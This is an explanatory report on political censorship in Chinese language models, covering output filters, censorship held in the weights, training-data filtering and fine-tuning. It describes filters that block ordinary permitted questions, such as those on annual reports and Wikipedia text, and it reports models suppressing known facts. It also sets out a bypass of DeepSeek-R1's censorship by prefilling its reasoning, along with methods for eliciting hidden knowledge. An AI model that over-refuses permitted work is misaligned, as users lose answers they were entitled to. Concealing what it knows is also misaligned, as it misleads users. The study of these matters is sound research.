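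The team also gave the filter a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To find examples, they trained one model to be strict and another to be lenient, and applied the label wherever the two disagreed. A company can block controversial material (strict mode) or let it pass (lenient mode). The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed violations and false alarms. The largest filter scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in lenient mode on one set of English questions, but 68.8 and 81.3 on another. Neither mode is best for both sets because the questions in each were labeled by different standards.

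Those tests cover general safety as well. Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", but the report defines it as the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about governments, historical events or public figures. Taken literally, that definition would not cover a true statement about the Tiananmen massacre. The commercial version may be broader. In its documentation for Qwen customers, Alibaba Cloud recommends input and output filters based on Qwen3Guard and lists "politics" among the violations they detect, along with pornography and violence.

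Customers can also put such filters around other companies' models. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Guardrails product overview* advertises them for models from OpenAI and Anthropic and for open models, "without modifying weights". A free plugin connects Alibaba's moderation service to Apache APISIX, an open-source program that passes requests between apps and servers. The plugin sends users' questions to the service and can also send the model's answers. If a company turns on live checking of answers, the default settings in Apache APISIX's *ai aliyun content moderation* provide a check every three seconds, on batches of up to 128 bytes (roughly 42 Chinese characters).

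None of these methods is a frontier alignment technique as defined earlier. Keyword lists don't draw on alignment research at all, but filters like DeepSeek's and Qwen3Guard draw on some of it, because they start from models that developers have already trained to follow instructions.

### Blocking too much

A filter has to detect forbidden material without information about why the user wants it, and recent measurements show that filters block work unrelated to politics.

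*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on nearly 3,000 questions about companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned Chinese company. The questions were about matters such as revenue growth, but the company's report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. A filter on GLM 5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), blocked a question about the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong.

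Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions that Spörer sent through the company's own API, the connection other programs use to send requests to a model. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. When Spörer sent the same 20 through another company's service, Kimi answered them all. The refusals therefore came from a filter on Moonshot's connection, not from the model. Three other Chinese models refused nothing, but Spörer reached them through intermediaries, so that result is little evidence about their makers' filters.

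Long documents make the problem worse. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had models play a guessing game with up to 1,024 randomly chosen opening paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Moonshot and Z.ai rejected the longest prompts without indicating which passage was at fault. By repeatedly halving the text, Potash found three paragraphs that triggered Moonshot's filter. They were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, an intellectual purged under Mao, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. The paragraph about Cheng was also enough to trigger Z.ai's filter, but Potash could not rule out that the cause was its mention of a prostitution charge, which Cheng denies.

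If the rate of three paragraphs in 1,024 (0.3%) is typical, a prompt of 100 random paragraphs has about a one in four chance of containing at least one that triggers the filter, and a single match blocks the whole request. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent. It let one prompt through twice, then blocked it ten times in a row.

The errors cluster around China. *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models look for information, found that Alibaba Cloud's filter blocked a Qwen model at every step when the subject was Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang or Li Peng, all former Chinese leaders. In the test's Wikipedia section, almost 98% of the filter's blocks involved Chinese history.

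These results all came from developers' connections rather than public chatbots, and refusal rates were low overall. In Spörer's main results, 18 of 23,736 attempts with Chinese models (0.08%) ended in a refusal. A filter that refused so rarely would cause no trouble with ordinary questions. But the official bank of permitted questions, of which at most 5% may be refused, covers many of the subjects where these filters make mistakes.

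### Answers that users have already seen

Services retract answers because chatbots display text as they write it. Alibaba Cloud's *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model* warns that users may see harmful fragments "long before the full response is reviewed". A service could hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, but the user would have to wait. Checking in small batches shortens the wait, but the filter must then assess the start of a sentence before the rest is available.

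In March 2025 the services leaked much of what they censored. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withdrew were on average nearly as long as their complete answers, so most of the text had already reached the user's computer. When a service blocked an answer after a search, the user's computer had also received the links, and Kimi sent an average of 27 per query. Ablove and colleagues expect that companies may fix these leaks.

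A visible retraction also tells the user that the answer was censored. Other Chinese platforms have been moving away from visible censorship. Weibo was already hiding some posts from everyone except their authors by 2012, and WeChat stopped telling users about blocked messages in 2016, according to Batke and Edelson. A company that wants to hide its chatbot's censorship in the same way has a reason to train the model to give an acceptable answer in the first place, even if its filter catches everything.

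### Models that leave the company's servers

An external filter does not move with the model to another server. Batke and Edelson note that a Chinese chatbot therefore gives more heavily censored answers on a Chinese cloud server than on a foreign one, where the filter is missing.

By DeepSeek's figures, R1 gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of adversarial questions with the company's filters and 85.9% without them. Anyone running R1 at home has the unfiltered version. The DeepSeek-AI Team acknowledges the problem and advises developers who build services on open models to add comparable filters. A developer outside China who does so can choose which standards the filters apply, and has no legal duty there to include China's political rules.

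## Does the model underneath have to be censored too?

If someone runs a downloaded model without the developer's filters, any remaining censorship should be in the weights. Researchers who tested Chinese models this way found heavy censorship in some and very little in others, even among models from the same company.

Two problems complicate the test. Many researchers access open-weight models through a hosting company, which may add its own filter or system prompt. Much of the testing has also been in English, while chatbots approved in China answer mostly in Chinese.

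### DeepSeek-R1 and the models around it

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) is the largest audit of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The researchers drew up 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet but were archived by the news organization China Digital Times. They used GPT-4o to write 1,164 questions about these topics and collected many more from Reddit and Twitter.

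They then dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. An older public set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese politics showed why this was necessary. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them because many were harmful requests with a Chinese theme. The researchers then put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

R1's censorship is easy to recognize. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on censored questions it left the reasoning blank and gave a stock answer or a refusal. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come.

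| Model | Stock pro-China answers | Refusals | Total censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.9% | 0.5% | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | no count | 0.13% (13 questions) | no count |

The totals for the distilled models include a few answers in which the model reasoned first and then refused or gave a stock reply.

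These figures are useful only for comparing models, not for measuring how often a model censors political questions in general. Questions were kept or dropped based on R1's answers, so any question that V3 censors and R1 answers was excluded. On questions that R1 censored, V3 answered about 87% without a refusal or a stock reply, although V3 had contributed to R1's training.

A better measurement for R1 comes from Naseh and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics and did not screen them by R1's answers. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics and more than 90% of them on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The topics still came from censored articles, but R1's weights clearly contain a lot of political censorship.

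The censorship is also narrow. R1 showed no sign of it when the researchers asked the model to summarize or translate the deleted articles. They could also get past it by starting the model's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary. This produced full answers to 97.9% of the 10,030 questions. The method requires writing into the model's reasoning, which is simple for someone who runs the weights but may be impossible in a company's app.

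The distilled models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples. Hardly any of R1's censorship carried over. The examples probably included very few censored answers, since the same researchers found that a few dozen were enough to make a small model censor its answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a similar case. One of DeepSeek's open models claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

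QwQ-32B's 13 refusals are harder to interpret. Naseh and colleagues write that the model had no strong censorship pattern, but they don't report how many stock answers it gave, and counting only refusals would have put R1 at 2.7%. They also found QwQ much stricter on its official website than when they ran it themselves, though they did not measure the difference. That fits a lightly censored model behind a strict filter.

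### A screen of 46 models

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared many more models on far fewer questions. He wrote 32 questions on subjects that the Chinese government restricts and matched each with a similar question about another country. For example, he paired Tiananmen with the shootings at Kent State University, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. A model that is merely cautious should treat both questions in a pair alike, so he measured political censorship by how differently a model treated them.

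Frank sent the questions to 46 models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, and got usable results from 38. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both had a gap of 74 percentage points. Meituan's model had a gap of 21 points, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Tencent's model had gaps between 10 and 20. Moonshot's Kimi-K2, MiniMax and an earlier DeepSeek V3 were all within 10 points of zero. Zhipu's GLM-4.5-air was slightly more willing to answer the Chinese questions than the other questions.

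So Chinese companies don't all censor their models to the same degree. Amazon's Nova also had a gap of 38 points, which means the measure reflects more than state rules.

These numbers need a lot of caution. An earlier version of the screen used only eight questions per condition, and several results collapsed or reversed when Frank expanded it:

| Model | Gap with 8 questions | Gap with 32 questions |
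|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

Frank attributes the changes to noise, since one answer out of eight moves the result by 12.5 points. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the largest changes. If Kimi-K2 really censored 9% of such questions, it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of censoring at least seven out of eight randomly chosen ones. Something else probably changed too, such as the mix of questions or the company hosting the model.

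Qwen3-8B's measured censorship rate depends heavily on the test method. It censored 74% of the Chinese subjects in the screen, but in Frank's other tests it refused 12.5% of questions in English and 25% in Chinese. A gap of 9 points on 32 questions is only three answers, so the screen can distinguish ERNIE from Kimi-K2 but can't rank the models in the middle.

### Recognizing a subject and responding to it

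Frank argues that models trained on much of the same text behave so differently because each developer's later training teaches them how to respond to sensitive subjects. Recognizing such a subject, he says, is easy, and nearly all models can do it. He calls the link between recognition and response "routing".

The evidence for recognition comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a model as it reads a question. Frank's probes perfectly separated politically sensitive questions from harmless ones in all nine models he studied closely. But they also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology, and even questions he had labelled at random, because a classifier with 48 examples and thousands of internal numbers can always find some dividing line.

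A harder test was to train the probe on five political subjects and see whether it could identify a sixth. In eight models, the probe was right 94% to 100% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with about 50% with random labels. One of the eight was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so a model doesn't need Chinese political training to represent these subjects as a group.

Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and found official propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B was accurate in 88% of cases and refused to answer in the other 12%. Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the question.

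One of the four was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and 78% of its answers contained propaganda. Naseh and colleagues had measured the same model's censorship rate at 0.29%, but they asked their questions in English and counted only refusals and stock answers. A low rate in their audit therefore does not mean that a model is politically uncensored in Chinese.

Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is Frank's clearest example of a model that detects sensitive topics without censoring its answers. It refused none of his political questions in English and one of 16 (6.2%) in Chinese. He concludes that 01.AI never trained the model to act on what it detects.

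The data don't fully support that conclusion. Frank left Yi out of his main results because of problems with data quality, and Yi is not among the eight models that passed the harder probe test. He also published scores for how closely nine other models' answers followed the official line, but not for Yi. With Yi, a Chinese company did release a model that rarely refuses, but its answers may still have been slanted.

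Frank also tried removing the internal signal for political sensitivity while a model was answering. Refusals stopped in all four models he tried, and in three of them the answers stayed mostly or partly accurate. However, the number of accurate answers in those three rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32. Qwen3-8B often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. When Frank computed the signal from a wider range of subjects, removing it cut Qwen3-8B's refusals only from about 24% to 18%.

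Frank's second paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn recognition of a sensitive subject into a refusal. A model processes text through a stack of layers, each with many units called attention heads that combine information from different words. The signal for a sensitive subject forms around layers 15 and 16. One head in layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, responds to that signal and sets off later heads that push the answer towards a refusal. Switching off the gate weakened five of the six later heads he tested.

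The gate's own effect is small, and it is not an on-off switch for censorship. Frank found similar arrangements in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, where they help produce refusals of harmful requests. This supports the claim that political refusal can use the same kind of mechanism as ordinary safety refusal, but it doesn't show which training method produced that mechanism in Qwen.

### What the form of a refusal reveals

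For models whose weights are not public, the wording of a refusal is one of the few clues to where it came from. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked models from the West, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. They sorted these by form:

- An *error refusal* is an error message in place of an answer.
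- A *canned refusal* is the same text returned to many different questions.
- A *generated refusal* is one the model words afresh.

The researchers assume that errors and canned texts come from filters and that generated refusals come from fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. Canned texts came from YandexGPT and GigaChat, the two Russian models, and occasionally from Baidu's chatbot. Every model generated some refusals, and YandexGPT, Qwen and Mistral generated the most.

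YandexGPT is therefore a likely example of censorship at both layers outside China. YandexGPT and GigaChat, which belongs to the state-controlled bank Sberbank, refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. A typical YandexGPT reply, to a question about Hunter Biden, was that many websites had information on the topic, with a link to Yandex's search page. DeepSeek and Qwen likewise refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about others.

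This pattern looks like censorship for a domestic audience, but Noels and colleagues warn they can't establish intent. Some generated refusals said only that the model didn't know the person. YandexGPT also often refused in Spanish, which has no obvious link to Russian politics.

The assumption about canned texts is doubtful too, since a trained model can repeat a stock sentence. R1's downloadable weights, run without a filter, repeatedly produce the sentence "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", followed by a description of the model as helpful and harmless. DeepSeek's earlier model gave nearly the same reply when Noels and colleagues asked about the dissident Liu Xiaobo.

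### Models from 2026

The most recent broad audit combines the two layers. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek and Doubao for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The four models refused 86% of requests when they were set in China, 24% when they were set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when they were set in invented cities. American models showed the same tendency at a much lower level (23% against zero).

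Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the provider as refusals and say they can't separate the effects of filters from those of the weights. Some of their results still suggest that the model itself does some of the censoring. Kimi gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it wrote about citizens' rights and official channels. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers deflected in similar ways. A filter that only blocks text can't write such answers, though a model following a system prompt could.

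In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by testing the released weights of nine models that can read images, seven from China and two from elsewhere. The newest was Qwen3.5-9B. The Chinese models framed sensitive subjects in the Chinese government's terms 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on which AI judge scored the answers. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such framing in every model, including the two from outside China. Some of what looks like censorship by a company may therefore come from the Chinese text that models learn from.

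The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found a similar language gap in Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26% of official talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In August 2026 Just Security published a commentary arguing that "a locally hosted Chinese model still carries CCP talking points". That is true of many Chinese models, but GLM-4-9B's Chinese answers contained no propaganda in Frank's small sample.

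### Could a company leave the model uncensored?

Weakly censored models seem to be good evidence that a company can rely on filters for political censorship. 01.AI took part in the regulator's 2024 review, and its Yi model almost never refuses. Alibaba runs one of China's main chatbots, and its QwQ-32B refused 13 of 10,030 questions. If companies can lawfully offer such models behind a filter, they don't strictly need to train a model to censor, let alone use frontier techniques to do it.

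But the weights a company releases may not be the ones it filed for approval. Its public service may run a larger model or a version with extra fine-tuning, or add political instructions in a system prompt. Outsiders can't check because, as Lin points out, they can't tell which behaviour in a closed system comes from the model and which from the filter. Sending the same question to the app and to the downloaded weights doesn't show this either, since a difference could come from the filter or from a different version of the model.

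This reply also applies to heavily censored weights. R1 shows that DeepSeek released a model with political censorship in its weights, but it doesn't show that the company needed that censorship for approval.

The national standard requires at least 90% of a model's unfiltered answers to be acceptable. Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions evenly from the standard's 31 risks. About 97 would concern subversion, national security and image, or separatism. The model could give a forbidden answer to all of these and still pass if it made no more than three mistakes on the other 903.

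No real model is likely to be that good on everything else, and the regulator also runs its own tests. So a company would take a large risk by submitting a model without political training or instructions. But the 90% threshold allows a model that handles only some of these subjects as the government wants, with a filter to catch the rest.

The refusal test could be much stricter. If it applies to the model alone, a model that refuses as rarely as QwQ-32B did would probably fail, although the question bank should contain more extreme questions than those Naseh and colleagues used. If being blocked by an input filter counts as a refusal, the same model could pass.

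## What does filtering the training text achieve?

The censorship that researchers find in downloaded weights may come from the training text rather than from fine-tuning. A model that gives a false or empty answer about the Tiananmen massacre may never have learned what happened, because its training text left the event out. It may have learned the government's account more strongly than any other, because most of the text repeated it. Or it may have learned the facts and then learned during fine-tuning not to state them.

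Only the first two are effects of the corpus. All three can look the same in a single answer, but they leave different traces:

| What happened in training | Typical answer | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The text left the fact out | invention or vagueness | the right answer never appears, however often someone asks |
| The state's account dominated the text | the official framing, mostly in the language of the state's media | the slant exists before any fine-tuning |
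| Later training suppressed the fact | a refusal, the official line or a falsehood | the right answer sometimes appears |

The differences between these results matter to a censor because a slanted model can still state a forbidden fact, and a suppressed fact remains in the weights, where someone else may recover it.

### How developers filter a corpus

The crudest method is a source blocklist, which drops whole websites. Chinese companies have a legal reason to use one, since the rules limit how much illegal material a source may contain. During a 2025 campaign, the company Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages, according to the regulator's report, quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

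A blocklist of websites misses copies of their text on other sites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open training corpus for wording from Chinese state media. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest had spread elsewhere on the web. Text that a government dislikes can spread in the same way.

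So developers also examine each document. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how to do this in *Deep Ignorance*. To remove text related to biological weapons, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. Software then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.

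The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology and everything else. In the final phase of training, the keyword rule alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier cut that to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

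Cheap filtering is still far from complete. Suppose one document in a thousand discusses a forbidden event. A corpus of 189 million documents, roughly the size of the Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, would contain 189,000 such documents. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave about 9,500. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents, it would delete 1.9 million of them, more than ten for every forbidden document removed. The developer would need to filter every language in the corpus, because a model can learn a fact in English and repeat it in Chinese.

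Developers outside authoritarian states may also want political filtering. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language text by topic to keep state propaganda out of a model. One reason was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI training data. The developers knew of no earlier model trained with such a filter.

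### Text that the state has already shaped

A Chinese developer who does no political filtering still starts with a censored corpus. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since May 2015, with Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication. On sensitive pages, Baidu Baike accepts only government media as sources. It had no page for the "June 4th Incident", and it returned an error when the researchers tried to create a similar entry. But Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries as Chinese-language Wikipedia, so developers had a good reason to train on it.

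Yang and Roberts compared two sets of word embeddings, one produced from each encyclopedia by the same algorithm. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The researchers measured whether words such as "election" lay closer to positive words, such as "stability", or to negative ones, such as "chaos". The two sets differed significantly on democracy, freedom, collective action, and Chinese historical events and figures. The researchers also used each set to build a program that rated the tone of news headlines. Although both programs learned from the same labelled headlines, they rated political headlines differently.

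This design rules out later training as the cause, because word embeddings have none. It can't fully isolate the effect of censorship, since the encyclopedias also differ in size and in who writes them. It also provides little evidence about missing facts, because the researchers could compare only words that appeared in both vocabularies. They had to drop six of the words they had chosen.

Waight and colleagues extended the question to large language models. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia.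 Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all three in the same way in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no change).

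The other two kinds of text also pushed the answers in that direction, but less. After training each version on its full 64,000 documents, the researchers asked, "Is China an autocracy?" The version trained on ordinary web pages still answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

Because the versions differed only in the added text, this is good evidence that state media can cause a slant. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model. The articles came near the end of Llama 2's training, when new text has more influence, and the later fine-tuning was brief and not about politics. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a complete reversal.

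Signs of the same slant appear in American models, whose makers had no duty to please Beijing. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers to hide which was which, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to China. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions about other subjects. On questions about China, an AI judge chose that answer 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus.

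The language gap alone doesn't prove that state media caused it, because Chinese text free of state influence might also be more favourable to China. The researchers therefore repeated the test in 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language. Models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the Llama 2 experiment. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in training corpora, so text that could produce such effects is widespread.

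A censor therefore gets some narrative steering without using any technique from alignment research. But this isn't enough for approval, because a model that praises the National People's Congress more warmly in Chinese may still give an accurate account of the Tiananmen massacre.

### What the training text leaves unexplained

Chinese models refuse political questions in Chinese more often than American models do, which would be unlikely if the Chinese web were the main cause of censorship. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

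Missing training text is a poor explanation for refusals, because removing text about an event would not by itself make a model apologize for being unable to discuss it. The apology has to come from later training or a filter.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, while Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A model might invent something like that because its training text never mentioned him, or because it was trained to avoid the truth about him.

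Pan and Xu tried to separate the causes in two ways. First, they asked the questions in both Chinese and English. Models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese text played a part, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Second, they looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly. The Chinese models refused these much less often and the difference between the two groups shrank, so general caution or weak technology can't explain the larger gap on sensitive questions.

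Neither test fully isolates the effect of the training text. A Chinese company may train on different English text as well as different Chinese text, and its fine-tuning may be stricter in one language. Pan and Xu warn that their study can't show that regulation caused the refusals. They also queried the models through APIs, where a provider's filter may have contributed to the refusals, and most of the models date from 2023. Liu and colleagues object more broadly that comparing models by country of origin mixes the effects of regulation with those of training data, design and alignment choices.

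A closer comparison uses two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba released, the base model produced by pretraining and the "instruct" model produced by later training that turns it into a chatbot. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained the base model to reproduce the instruct model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. They then measured how much the two still differed on 518 groups of new prompts. If the later training had only taught Qwen to chat, the match should have held on every subject.

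It broke down on politically sensitive questions about China. For those questions, the difference was four to five standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts, depending on the measure. Meta's Llama 2 showed no such jump under the same procedure. Something in Qwen's later training therefore changed how the model processes these questions in particular.

The signal was much weaker than for most of the hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately planted in other models, and Haselhorst and colleagues say it can't show that Alibaba intended the change. It also doesn't measure the model's answers. The method shows that later training added something political, but it cancels out whatever the two versions have in common, so it can't detect or measure a slant that both inherited from the corpus.

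### Facts that censored models still hold

Chinese developers do not seem to have removed all forbidden facts from their training text. If they had, questioning their models could not bring those facts out, but it sometimes does. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but occasionally answer the same questions correctly. A model is unlikely to guess specific names and events by chance, so it must have learned them.

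The test used 90 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, Xinjiang and the Great Leap Forward. Three much larger models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, all scored below 30% for honesty but gave far more truthful answers when the researchers changed how they asked. According to the online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, GLM, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo were fairly truthful without such changes.

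The researchers looked for questions that Qwen3 sometimes answered correctly and sometimes falsely, which limits what the result can prove. If a fact were missing from the training text, Qwen3 would never have answered the question correctly, so they would probably have left it out. The result therefore shows that much, but not necessarily all, of the forbidden material got through. Facts about obscure dissidents and local protests may well be missing.

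The evidence about famous events, though, is consistent. Naseh and colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 to give full answers to nearly all the questions it had censored, without teaching it anything new. Whatever filtering these companies did to their training text, they relied on something else to stop their models from discussing the best-known subjects.

### Could a model be ignorant of Tiananmen?

Filtering can leave lasting gaps in a model's knowledge of some fields. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full corpus. On the harder of two tests of the biology that had been filtered out, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They did not appear to do worse on tests of other subjects or common sense.

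The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps. The models still did worse than one trained on unfiltered text. By comparison, safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' resistance to retraining is the most promising result in the alignment literature for a government that wants its censorship to survive in downloaded models.

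Filtering would probably work less well for Tiananmen than for technical biology. Technical biology appears in relatively few documents, which use a distinctive vocabulary, whereas the massacre is mentioned in news reports, biographies, novels, travel guides and histories of Hong Kong, often in a single sentence. Filtering out the word "Tiananmen" would also remove text about the gate and the public square, and would miss text by people who write "May 35th" instead to avoid censors.

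Ignorance of political events would also be easier to reverse than ignorance of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a lack of suitable text could hold back anyone trying to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and they note that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. Accurate accounts of Tiananmen are available for free outside China. A user may not need to retrain the model, because the filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A chatbot that searches the web gets such passages automatically.

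A developer could add circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject. Together with filtering, it stopped models from using a passage supplied in the prompt. But none of the combinations stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

Even successful filtering might make a chatbot less compliant with censorship, because a model trained without any mention of an event can't recognize questions about it as ones to refuse. It might invent an answer instead, as one model did about Liu Xiaobo. Researchers have also found that filtering out toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as following a set of principles, and loyalty to the official line looks more like a tendency.

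A developer also cannot easily replace the removed material with a false account. When O'Brien and colleagues added AI-written documents containing incorrect biology, the models were no better at resisting the real material and often scored higher on the tests they were supposed to fail. The researchers suspect that the documents did not produce a coherent false belief because each was written separately. State media might work better, since Waight and colleagues expect large amounts of consistently worded text to have the most influence.

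The least certain part is how much filtering harms general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed 8.4% of the main corpus without lowering test scores in other fields, but those scores would barely change if a model lacked part of one country's history. To remove Tiananmen thoroughly, a developer would have to delete or rewrite much of the text on Deng Xiaoping, Hong Kong and China's foreign relations since 1989, subjects on which an approved chatbot must answer permitted questions. A company would also have to pretrain its own model, so the many services built on another company's model couldn't use this method.

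## How much fine-tuning on approved answers is needed?

Very little fine-tuning is needed if the only aim is to make a model censor its answers on one subject. Naseh and colleagues added 30 examples to a small model's training data, and the model then censored more than 95% of its answers to new questions about Taiwan. A public chatbot needs more, because it must cover many subjects and still answer questions the rules permit. There is much less evidence on how much more it needs.

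### How supervised fine-tuning works

The developer starts with a file of questions, each with the answer the model should give. Staff can write these answers, copy them from official statements or collect them from another model that already gives approved answers.

The training program feeds the model a question and its approved answer. At each point in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program looks up the probability of the approved one. For a question x and an approved answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the program minimizes the negative log-probability of the answer:

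Loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Tokens to which the model assigns a low probability add the most to the loss. Suppose the approved answer begins "Taiwan has always been", and the model gives "always" a probability of 2%. That token adds 3.9 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.1. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and moves on to the next examples. One pass through the file is called an epoch, and most developers make several.

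The formula has no term for truth or harm. It measures only how closely the model would reproduce the approved text.

A model trained only on approved political answers may get worse at other tasks or start treating ordinary questions as sensitive. Developers therefore mix in ordinary examples, so that changes that damage ordinary answers also increase the training loss. *FalseReject* (2025), a paper on reducing needless refusals, uses nine ordinary examples for every safety example.

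### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory because it adjusts every weight. For each one, the program has to store the weight itself, the direction of its next change and running averages of earlier changes. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, which is more than a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold.

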